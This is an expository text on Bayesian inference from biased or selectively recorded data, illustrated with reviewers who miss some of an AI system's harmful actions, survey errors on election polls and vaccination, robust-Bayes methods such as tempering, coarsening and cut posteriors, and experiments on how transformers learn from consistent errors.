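Sources can share errors even when their correlation is low, as in the common-cause model. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers for a fifth of 2,000 pairs so that a group of judges with a similar bias failed together. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, their verdict was wrong 21% of the time.

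## True records from an unrepresentative selection

Even when every record is correct, a learner can reach a false conclusion if the recorded actions differ from the unrecorded ones. Suppose the AI system performs a million actions, 100,000 (10%) of them harmful, and the reviewers never mislabel one. But an action enters their file only when somebody reports its outcome. People report on 47% of the harmless actions and 27% of the harmful ones, because much of the harm goes unnoticed. The file then holds 450,000 true records, of which 27,000, or 6%, are marked "harmful".

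A learner that treats the file as a fair sample becomes 95% sure that the harm rate is between 5.9% and 6.1%. The true rate, 10%, is about 113 posterior standard deviations away. Rechecking all 450,000 records in the file would turn up no mistakes. Reviewers who miss 40% of harm would also produce a recorded rate of 6%, but rechecking their records would reveal the false ones.

### When a learner may ignore the selection

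A complete likelihood covers the values on file and also the fact that these values are on file while others are missing. Write θ for what the learner wants to know, φ for whatever governs the selection, and "pattern" for the list of which values are recorded and which are missing. Then

P(recorded values, pattern | θ, φ) = Σ P(all values | θ) × P(pattern | all values, φ)

where the sum runs over everything that the missing values could be.

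Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian learner may leave out the selection factor, P(pattern | all values, φ). First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that, given the recorded values, the probability of the pattern does not depend on the missing ones. The factor is then the same in every term of the sum over possible missing values, so it can be taken outside the sum. Second, the unknowns θ and φ must be "distinct", meaning that before seeing the data, knowing φ would tell the learner nothing about θ. When both conditions hold, the factor has no effect on the posterior for θ, and statisticians call the selection ignorable. Rubin describes these as the weakest general conditions for leaving the factor out.

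For the reviewers, let u be the share of harmful actions that enter the file and v the share of harmless ones. With x records marked "harmful", y marked "harmless" and z actions missing, the likelihood is

(hu)ˣ × [(1 − h)v]ʸ × [1 − hu − (1 − h)v]ᶻ

If u = v, this likelihood is the product of hˣ(1 − h)ʸ, the ordinary likelihood for correct records, and a factor that does not contain h. In the example, u is 0.27 and v is 0.47, so the learner cannot ignore how the records were selected.

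Selection can be very uneven and still be ignorable. Suppose a log lists the type of every action, and reviewers examine a random half of the actions that delete files but only a random 5% of the rest. Deletions make up 20% of actions and do harm 30% of the time, while the others do harm 5% of the time, so 10% of all actions do harm. About 23% of the examined actions will be harmful, and a learner whose model leaves out the type of action will settle on that figure. But because the reviewers chose at random within each type, a learner that estimates a separate rate for each type and weights the two by their shares of the log gets the correct total, 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

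When harm affects which actions enter the file, the harm rate is only partially identified, as it was when the miss rate was unknown. The learner knows that 2.7% of all actions are on file as harmful, 42.3% as harmless, and 55% are missing. The harm rate can therefore be anywhere from 2.7%, if none of the missing actions did harm, to 57.7%, if all did.

### The error in an average

A formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the size of the error that selection causes in an average. Let f be the share of the population on record and σ the standard deviation of the value in the population. Let R be 1 for members on record and 0 for the rest, and let ρ be the correlation between R and the value across the whole population. Then

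average of the records − average of the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any selection as long as the recorded values are correct. The average of the records is the population average of R times the value, divided by f, so its error is the covariance of R and the value, divided by f. This covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of R. Since R is 1 for a share f of the population, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing the covariance by f gives the formula.

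In the reviewers' case, ρ is about −0.12, √((1 − f)/f) is 1.11 and σ is 0.3, which multiply to give the error of −0.04. A random sample of n actions has a typical error of 0.3/√n, which is 0.04 when n is 56. The 450,000 true records therefore give an estimate of the harm rate about as accurate as one from 56 random records.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ small, typically about 1/√N in a population of size N. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ√(N − 1), so it grows with N if ρ stays fixed. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

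He illustrates it with the US presidential election of 2016. By his rough estimate, all the polls of the final weeks together may have reached 1% of the 231,557,000 eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of the voters support Donald Trump, and that his supporters are 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than everyone else, for example 0.95% against 1.05%. Then:

- ρ = −0.001 × 0.5/√(0.01 × 0.99), or about −0.005.
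- The error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −0.025, so the polls put Trump's support at 47.5%.
- A random sample of n voters has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which equals 0.025 when n is 400.

The polls would therefore be about as accurate as 400 random answers, which have a margin of error of five percentage points. The usual formula for 2.3 million answers gives a margin of less than 0.07 points, and the true value would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate. In a town of 10,000 voters with the same response rates, the combined polls would reach 100 people. The bias would still be 2.5 points, but this is only half a standard error, so the formula's interval would usually contain the true value.

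The value of −0.005 is realistic. Meng obtained it by comparing Trump's actual vote with the unweighted answers to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. The correlation looks small partly because so few people respond. As Meng acknowledges, a gap of 0.1 percentage points in response rates is large next to a response rate of 1%. If the gap were a tenth as large, the 2.3 million answers would be as accurate as a random sample of about 40,000.

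A large, self-selected data set can be the better choice. Meng compares a 1% random survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If non-response has made the survey's ρ five times what random sampling typically gives for a population the size of the US electorate, the records are better as long as their ρ is below 0.0068. Every value Meng found in the election data is below that limit. If the records cover only half the population, the limit falls to 0.0034, which some of those values exceed.

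### Surveys of vaccination in the United States

A learner can't calculate ρ from the records alone, because R is 1 for every member on file, so it needs the true average from another source. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine to check three surveys of adults from early 2021.

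Delphi–Facebook invited random samples of active Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse drew households at random from the roughly 81% of addresses on its list for which it had a phone number or an email address. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to panellists who had none at home. The margins in the table follow from the sample sizes and the surveys' design effects, the factors by which weighting increases the variance.

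| Survey | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | ±0.2 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | ±0.7 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | ±3 points |

Axios–Ipsos's intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse's missed it in almost all. *Are We There Yet?* (2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the share vaccinated in late April as 73% according to Delphi–Facebook, 69% according to the Household Pulse and 57% according to the CDC. Delphi–Facebook's error of 16 points is typical of a random sample of about ten people. The CDC's count may be off, but even if it were wrong by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's error in May would still be at least 14 points.

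*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and missed the official vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average. A survey with 2,700 responses missed it by 14. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized US surveys, and two missed the benchmark. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official rate, with a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

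Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped to run the Facebook survey in the US, accept that it overestimated vaccination. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), their reply to the earlier version, they object to using ρ as a general measure of quality, because when people give false answers, the calculated ρ combines these errors with the effect of selection. They add that the survey's purpose was to follow trends and compare places. In their simulation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did.

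Bradley and colleagues answer that the big surveys also got the trend wrong, because they overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. A simple model from Reinhart and Tibshirani shows how this can happen even if the mix of people who respond stays the same. In the model, one half of the population is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 30% of people are vaccinated, the survey estimate is 36%, and when 60% are, it is 72%. The estimate correctly doubles, but its error also doubles, from 6 to 12 points. On this evidence, a survey with steady selection can be useful for the direction of a trend even when it is badly wrong about the level.

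The reviewers' file can be used in the same way only while people report a constant share of harmful actions. Suppose better monitoring raises that share from 27% to 47%, matching the share for harmless actions. The recorded harm rate rises from 6% to 10%, and a learner that takes this as a trend will conclude that the AI system has become more dangerous, when only the monitoring has changed.

### Random audits

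A random audit works here much as it does when reviewers miss harm, except that the auditor samples from the 550,000 actions missing from the file, 13.3% of which did harm. Combining a sample of 1,000 with the file gives a 95% interval of about 0.088 to 0.112 for the overall harm rate.

An audit needs a complete list of actions to sample from. If the AI system can take actions that its log does not record, even a random sample of the log will miss them, much as the Household Pulse missed households without contact details.

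The auditor must also be able to determine the outcome of every case drawn. Suppose the auditor can't do this for half of the harmful actions in the sample and drops these cases. The estimate falls to about 0.066, close to the 0.06 estimated from the file without an audit. Keeping the unresolved cases in the calculation instead gives a range, from 0.064 if none were harmful to 0.10 if all were. The range is narrow because only about 7% of the sample is unresolved, whereas 55% of all actions are missing from the file.

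### Reweighting

If an audit is impossible, the learner can give more weight to records of under-represented kinds of action. The standard weight is one divided by the probability that an action of that kind is recorded. If reviewers examine half of the deletions and 5% of other actions, each recorded deletion counts as 2 actions and every other record counts as 20. The weighted harm rate is then 10%.

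Reweighting assumes that harmful and harmless actions of the same kind are equally likely to be recorded, and that every kind has some chance of being recorded. If leaks of private data are never noticed, the file contains none, and no weighting can make up for their absence. The estimated probabilities of being recorded must also be roughly right. Meng warns that these are never known even approximately when the selection is only partly understood, and that underestimating a small probability can give one record an enormous weight.

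The vaccination surveys suggest that these assumptions often fail. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39% of US adults. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate Delphi–Facebook's method. This increased its error by one point, to 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the gap between the two surveys must therefore come from something other than the difference in weighting, most likely Axios–Ipsos's careful recruitment.

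### Modelling the selection

A learner can also keep the selection in its model, as the Scientist AI proposal does with its selection variables. For the reviewers, the odds of harm on file are the true odds multiplied by u/v, so the learner can recover the true rate if it knows this ratio:

| Assumed value of u/v | Harm rate inferred from a recorded rate of 6% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
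| 0.57 (the true ratio) | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20% |

The learner can estimate the recorded rate very precisely from the 450,000 records, but almost everything it believes about the ratio has to come from outside the file. Meng proposes learning about selection from past cases where the truth later became known. For example, each state's 2016 value of ρ could serve as a prior for the 2020 election. This assumes that people's willingness to respond changes little between elections.

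The reviewers could get the ratio from an audit of an earlier version of the AI system, provided that people notice the new version's harms as easily as they noticed the old one's. Suppose the ratio was 0.57 for the old version but has fallen to 0.25 because the new version's harms are less visible. If 20% of the new version's actions do harm, only about 6% of the actions in the file will be harmful, and the learner's corrected estimate will be only about 10%.

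## Methods that limit the damage

The corrections described so far need information from outside the records, for example from an audit or a second reviewer. A learner without it can still change Bayes' rule so that a wrong model does less harm. Jewson calls this a new and fast-moving field. Several of its methods start with one adjustment to the likelihood.

### Tempering the likelihood

A tempered posterior reduces the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

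posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

A learner can give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the learner ignores the data. If the records are independent, w = 1/2 makes 10,000 of them count as 5,000.

A fixed power only delays false certainty. If reviewers miss 40% of harm and the learner trusts them, it still settles on a harm rate of 0.06, but needs twice as many records to become equally sure. To keep the learner in doubt permanently, the power has to fall as records accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose

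w = α/(α + n)

where n is the number of records and α is a number chosen in advance. The n records then count as wn, which never exceeds α.

Suppose α is 100. With 10,000 records the power is 100/10,100, so the records count as about 99. If 600 of them are marked "harmful", those count as about 6 of the 99. With a flat prior, the learner's 95% interval runs from about 0.028 to 0.125, compared with 0.056 to 0.065 under the ordinary rule. The interval again contains the true rate, 0.10, but the most probable rate is still 0.06, and a million more records would barely change the interval.

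Tempering makes the posterior less certain but does not remove the bias, and it widens the posterior in both directions. The tempered posterior assigns a probability of about 40% to harm rates below 0.06, even though these reviewers never raise false alarms and so cannot exaggerate harm. Someone who knew only that the reviewers sometimes miss harm could rule out nearly all of that 40%.

Tempering also cannot change which of two hypotheses the data favour. In the earlier choice between harm rates of 0.02 and 0.10, with reviewers who missed 60% of harm, 1,000 records favoured the false rate of 0.02 by about 35 million to 1. Tempering with α = 100 reduces the odds to about 5 to 1, but they still favour the false rate.

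The same limit also restricts how confident a learner can become when the data are good. Suppose the reviewers are perfect and the learner is choosing between the true rate of 0.10 and a false rate of 0.05. With α = 100, the odds in favour of the true rate can never exceed about 8 to 1 with typical records, while the ordinary rule gives odds of 930 million to 1 after 1,000 records. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior can be too spread out if the data are better than expected.

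### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson derive their formula by changing what the learner conditions on. They suppose that the records are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. The learner conditions only on the ideal data being close to the records, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner rarely knows how close they are, so it gives the allowed distance an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result is called the coarsened posterior, and the tempered posterior with w = α/(α + n) approximates it.

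They illustrate the method with an experiment with two possible outcomes, like a coin flip. The learner starts with even odds that the coin is fair. If the learner expects recording errors to shift the share of heads by about 0.02, α should be 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. If the coin is fair but errors raise the recorded share of heads to 51%, then after 100,000 flips the ordinary posterior typically gives odds of about 1.9 million to 1 against a fair coin, while the coarsened posterior still gives a fair coin a probability of about 96%. If the recorded share is 56%, well beyond the expected error, that 96% falls to about 0.4%.

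The same reasoning explains why α = 100 worked for the reviewers. The divergence between a recorded rate of 6% and a true rate of 10% is about 0.0102, and 1/0.0102 is about 98, so the chosen α happened to match the size of the bias. If the reviewers instead miss 80% of harm, they record a rate of 2%, and the interval with α = 100 runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

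Choosing α well thus requires some idea of how large the bias is. A learner that also knows the bias's direction can do better by including both size and direction in the error model. Miller and Dunson similarly say that modeling how the corruption arises is the most sensible approach when this is easy to do.

"Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening" (Miller and Dunson, 2019) proposes a method for complex models, where correcting the model is often impractical. Its "coarsened" posterior assumes only that the observed data are close to data the model could generate. In one example, the data come from two groups with slightly skewed distributions, but the learner assumes that every group has a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior favours more and more groups, because the model can reproduce the skew only by adding groups, while the coarsened posterior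 settles on two.

*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead measures closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the reviewers allowed a total variation of up to 0.04, every harm rate from 0.02 to 0.10 would be compatible with a recorded rate of 0.06. The true rate is only just inside this range, so the learner would again need to know roughly how large the bias is.

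### When the posterior misses the best available model

The learner that trusted its reviewers at least found the hypothesis that best predicts the records. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* shows that an ordinary posterior can fail to find the best-predicting hypothesis at realistic sample sizes.

In the main experiment, each data point has 50 inputs and one outcome. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The learner is not told how many inputs matter, so it considers models that use anywhere from none to all 50. It assumes the noise has the same variance for every point. When this is true, the learner performs very well.

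They then break the assumption. For each point they toss a fair coin, and if it lands heads, they set all the inputs and the outcome to zero. The remaining points have twice the original noise variance, so the average variance does not change. The zero points fit the true relationship perfectly, and the model with four inputs and the right coefficients is still the best one available.

The ordinary posterior nevertheless favours models with far too many inputs. Its predictions are poor, and it overstates their accuracy. It recovers only with very large samples, and it needs even more data when there are 100 inputs to choose from. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that a learner with unlimited inputs would never recover.

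Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to averaging. A Bayesian forecast averages over many hypotheses, and the average can give the data a higher likelihood than any single hypothesis does. Complicated models can therefore gain posterior probability by doing well in combination, even though each is far from the truth. This is a problem for someone who wants small squared errors or the right list of inputs, but not for someone who cares only about the likelihood of the next observation.

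Their remedy, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose the power w. For each candidate power, it works through the records in order:

1. It calculates the tempered posterior from the earlier records.
2. It scores each hypothesis by its log loss on the next record, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to that record.
3. It averages these scores over the posterior and adds the result to a running total.

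SafeBayes then picks the power with the lowest total. It scores the hypotheses separately before averaging, so hypotheses that do well only in combination lose their advantage. In the experiments, it soon found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as many points as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a particularly nasty example, and say more study is needed to tell whether real data behave like this. Wu and Martin found a weakness in SafeBayes on a simpler problem, estimating a mean when the assumed variance is too small. Its 95% intervals contained the true mean less often as the assumed variance fell further below the true variance.

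SafeBayes would do little for the learner that trusts its reviewers. It sets the power on the likelihood far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. Here the posterior concentrates quickly on 0.06, which predicts the next record as well as any harm rate can. SafeBayes would therefore temper the likelihood very little, and the learner would remain certain of the wrong rate.

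### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−loss)

If the loss is minus the log likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. To justify using other losses, they argue that new beliefs should balance low expected loss against closeness to the prior. They also require that updating on two records together gives the same result as updating on one and then the other. They prove that this requirement forces the learner to measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the formula follows.

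Another loss can reduce the influence of stray records. Suppose an instrument gives ten readings of 10, but a clerk types one as 100. With a flat prior, a squared-error loss, which corresponds to a normal likelihood, centres the posterior on the mean, 19. An absolute-error loss puts the posterior's peak at the median, 10. Jewson explains that log loss grows without limit as a record's probability under the model approaches zero, so a single very improbable record can outweigh many ordinary ones.

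Another reason is that the learner no longer needs to model everything. Wu and Martin estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. They first used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on simulated data that did not follow it. When the mismatch was severe, the intervals missed the right threshold far too often under all four ways of choosing the power. They then used a loss that counts the patients a given threshold misclassifies. When they chose the power to give the stated coverage, the 95% intervals contained the right threshold about 95% of the time.

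A robust loss cannot correct for the harm that reviewers miss, because a wrong "harmless" record looks exactly like a correct one and leaves no outlier to discount. As Jewson describes, many robust losses are also lowest where the model matches the source of the data. For the learner that assumes perfect reviewers, this minimum is at 0.06. The corrected penalties of Natarajan and colleagues remove the bias, but someone has to supply the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

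A loss also has no natural scale, whereas the scale of the log likelihood is fixed because probabilities must add up to one. Doubling the loss doesn't change which value minimizes it, but it squares the factor by which the data change the odds. If the prior odds are even and the loss gives odds of 1 to 10 that an action is harmful, doubling it makes them 1 to 100. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second.

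Jewson therefore warns that the uncertainty from such a posterior may be meaningless until someone calibrates the loss. A single power generally cannot give the right spread for every unknown at once. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that the posterior is a statement of belief only with log loss, and is otherwise a method for choosing decisions. Bissiri and colleagues regard it as a valid update of beliefs with other losses too, but even on their view, a guardrail's threshold makes sense only once the scale of the loss is settled.

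### Cutting off the doubtful data

Sometimes the learner trusts one part of its data more than another. Suppose that an auditor has established the truth about 200 randomly chosen actions, 20 of which did harm, and that the reviewers have labelled 10,000 others. Write T for the auditor's trusted data and S for the reviewers' suspect data. The ordinary posterior for the harm rate h and the miss rate m is

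P(h, m | T, S) = P(h | T, S) × P(m | h, S)

The cut posterior, which Martyn Plummer defined in 2015, removes S from the first factor:

P(h | T) × P(m | h, S)

*Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) explains that the doubtful data can then no longer affect the trusted estimate, while uncertainty about that estimate still carries over to the other unknowns. Here the audit alone gives a 95% interval for the harm rate of about 0.066 to 0.150. The reviewers mark 6% of actions "harmful", so if they raise no false alarms, this interval implies that they miss between about 9% and 60% of harmful actions.

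*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) points out that using a cut posterior is not Bayesian inference, since the learner ignores relevant data when estimating the shared unknown. It adds that when trusted data are scarce, using a little information from the doubtful part can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias. Semi-modular inference controls how much is used through a power between 0, which gives the cut posterior, and 1, which gives the ordinary one. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) also uses this method.

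The table below shows the results of applying three such powers to the reviewers' 10,000 records. The learner takes the labels at face value and combines them with the audit. The last column is the typical (root mean square) error of the estimated harm rate.

| Power on the reviewers' records | 95% interval for the harm rate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.066 to 0.150 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 to 0.124 | 0.019 |
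| 1 (ordinary) | 0.056 to 0.066 | 0.039 |

The small power does slightly better than a full cut, but this depends on the size of the bias, which the learner has to guess or estimate. A cut assumes the learner has identified the right part of the data to trust. If the auditor overlooks the same harms as the reviewers, the cut only prevents the rest of the data from changing a wrong answer.

Astronomers face a similar problem with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars used to measure the expansion of the universe. Other kinds of explosion can look like them and are harder to model, and upcoming surveys will confirm the type of only about 1% of the objects they find. In *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels*, Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues (2026) make two cuts. They take the probability that each object is a type Ia supernova from a separate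 classifier and do not update it using the cosmological model. They also leave out the likelihood of the poorly understood objects. They draw a set of labels from the classifier's probabilities, fit the trusted model to the objects labelled type Ia, repeat this many times and average the results.

Autenrieth and colleagues prove that this method recovers the right answer if the trusted model is correct and the classifier's probabilities are suitably calibrated (roughly, that they match the true frequencies). They also show that a classifier can predict types well and still lead to unreliable conclusions. A classifier trained on the reviewers' own verdicts would fail the calibration condition because it would learn to label the harms they missed as harmless.

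### Predictive checks

A predictive check leaves Bayes' rule as it is and tests the result. The learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. If the real data look unusual compared with the simulated ones, something in the model is probably wrong.

Such a check can detect that reviewers differ. In the earlier example of careful and careless reviewers, the number of "harmful" records varies more from batch to batch than the learner's model predicts. With 100 batches, the observed variance would typically be nearly five standard deviations above the prediction. But if every reviewer misses 40% of harm, the simulated records match the real ones, so the check does not detect the error.

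A model can fail the check even when its conclusion is right. Suppose again that the reviewers miss 40% of harm, and that the learner assumes they miss none and considers only harm rates of 0.02 and 0.10. After 1,000 typical records, it is almost certain of 0.10, the true rate. At that rate, perfect reviewers would mark about 100 records "harmful", but the actual reviewers mark 60, which is more than four standard deviations lower. The model fails the check because it wrongly assumes that the reviewers are perfect. If someone responds by allowing every harm rate, the learner will move to the wrong rate, 0.06, and pass the check.

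Checking the learner against the auditor's 200 actions is more useful. A learner whose posterior is concentrated near a harmful-action rate of 0.06 predicts about 12 harmful actions among them, and gives a count of 20 or more only about a 2% chance.

### How far a small change in the model can move the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the model slightly and observes how far the conclusion moves. Jewson notes that formal sensitivity analyses of the likelihood are rare. Owhadi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even a tiny change to the model can move the conclusion as far as it can go, which they call brittleness.

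In the first theorem, two models are close if the distributions they assign to the data are close in total variation. The result also holds for the Prokhorov metric, which tolerates small shifts in the measured values as well. The theorem applies to measurements on a continuous scale and assumes that no hypothesis gives much probability to any very small interval. Then, however small the permitted distance between models, the posterior estimate can reach either end of the range that the original hypotheses allow once the measurements are precise enough. This is true for any number of measurements. A second theorem gives a similar result for priors that agree only on finitely many features of the data's distribution, such as its mean and variance.

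For example, a learner wants to estimate the mean of a distribution between 0 and 1 from one measurement, 0.5. Its hypotheses range from distributions concentrated near 0 to distributions concentrated near 1, and its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. A second model is identical except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where nearly every hypothesis has a billionth of its original probability density. Only the hypotheses most concentrated near 1 keep their original density there. The two models differ very little in total variation because the interval is narrow. But the measurement falls inside it, so the second model's posterior estimate is close to 1. A similar change can bring the estimate close to 0.

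Owhadi and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the worst models depend on the data, since the gap has to be where the measurement falls. They reply that the worst case in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting all such analyses. The second is that these models look unrealistic because they make the observed data extremely improbable. Owhadi and colleagues respond by limiting how much the hypotheses can disagree about the probability of the data.

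In this second example, the learner wants to know the probability that a measurement exceeds 0.75, and every permitted prior puts it at 0.5 or less. Suppose that each hypothesis must give every observed measurement a probability within a factor γ of a fixed reference value. After n precise measurements, the highest possible posterior estimate is

1/(1 + γ^(−2n))

If γ is 1, all hypotheses give the data the same probability, so the estimate cannot rise above 0.5, but the learner also cannot learn anything. If γ is 1.01, the highest estimate is about 0.88 after 100 measurements and almost exactly 1 after 1,000. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since a learner can learn from data only if its hypotheses give the data different probabilities.

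Owhadi and colleagues cite a result that the posterior's sensitivity to small changes grows without limit as data accumulate, even when Kullback–Leibler divergence is the measure of closeness.

The theorems show that a bad model exists near every ordinary one, but not that anyone is likely to choose it. The limits on learning from data corrupted by an adversary are similar in this respect. Owhadi and colleagues accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness, and suggest asking instead how often data from a plausible source would lead two similar priors to different conclusions. That seems the better question for genuine data, since nobody has deliberately built a model with a gap where the measurements fall.

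Brittleness also does not explain the mistake about the reviewers. Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and a reviewer's record has only two. A learner that considers every harm rate responds smoothly to the missed harm, which lowers both the recorded rate and the learner's estimate by 0.04.

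## What trained AI models learn from random and consistent errors

The learner so far has applied Bayes' rule exactly, which is practical only for small problems. Developers instead train large AI models by adjusting a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network gives high probability to its training data. Whether consistent errors mislead such a network as they mislead a Bayesian learner depends partly on how closely this training approximates Bayes' rule.

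### How far a network resembles a Bayesian learner

Developers usually train a network to minimize its average log loss. With plenty of data, this means minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source of the data, so the network has the same target as a Bayesian posterior. A network trained on verdicts from reviewers who miss 40% of harm should therefore predict "harmful" 6% of the time, like the Bayesian learner that trusted them.

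With less data, a network's predictions should be compared with the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Networks can come close to it on problems where researchers can calculate the right answer. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to take in a data set and produce samples from the posterior (*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, 2025). For several common statistical models, the samples were about as good as those from standard methods. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves that a transformer can approximate the posterior predictive for one family of curve-fitting problems.

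Both papers study networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. Nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary language, so one cannot tell whether a network performs Bayesian inference or relies on learned shortcuts, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) accordingly uses Bayes' rule as a benchmark for testing transformers and doesn't assume that they follow it.

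Unlike a Bayesian posterior from independent records, which is the same whatever order they arrive in, a trained network retains traces of the order in which it saw its data. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers further trained a language model in six stages. When they averaged the model's internal activations for material from each stage, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

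Training also produces a single set of weights, not a list of hypotheses with their probabilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews research that treats the final weights as roughly a random draw from a posterior. But one draw does not show how wide the posterior is, so a developer cannot use it to find the probability that the reviewers miss harm.

### Random errors and consistent false rules

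In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

The usual test of such a model is whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one specific wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test exaggerates the preference for truth when errors are random. Suppose an error can take 12 forms. A model that merely reproduces frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong form about 4%, so it passes the test without favouring the truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together, and a model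 that merely reproduces frequencies then scores exactly 50%.

His model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but the score was still only 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The model therefore had a modest preference for the truth over random errors but no preference for it over the consistent rule. The older test gave a score of 87.4% for random errors.

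A perfect predictor of this data would score 50%, since half of the solutions are correct. The extra nine points are a departure from ideal Bayesian prediction, though a welcome one. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on these problems, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters.

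Krestnikov then trained models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems:

| How the wrong answer in the training data arises | Share of probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from 17 or 18 possibilities on average | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule for every problem of a type | 49.3–50.7% |
| Picked by a digit that is visible in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
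| No wrong answers | 96.4–99.0% |

When a digit determines the wrong answer, the errors look varied but the model can learn to predict them, and the share on the correct answer falls below 50%. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 65% of the combined probability of that answer and the particular wrong one determined by the digit, so the fall does not mean that the models favoured the falsehood. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less confident in the correct one.

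Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour the truth because a correct rule takes less information to describe than a collection of errors. A Bayesian learner can build the same preference for simplicity into its prior. He tested this explanation by lengthening a false rule so that it required 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. If simplicity were the reason, the correct answer's share should have risen as the false rule grew. In the 86-million-parameter model, that share was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64, and he withdrew the claim. The 55.6% is an exception to his main finding, because the model favoured the truth over a single consistent false rule. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

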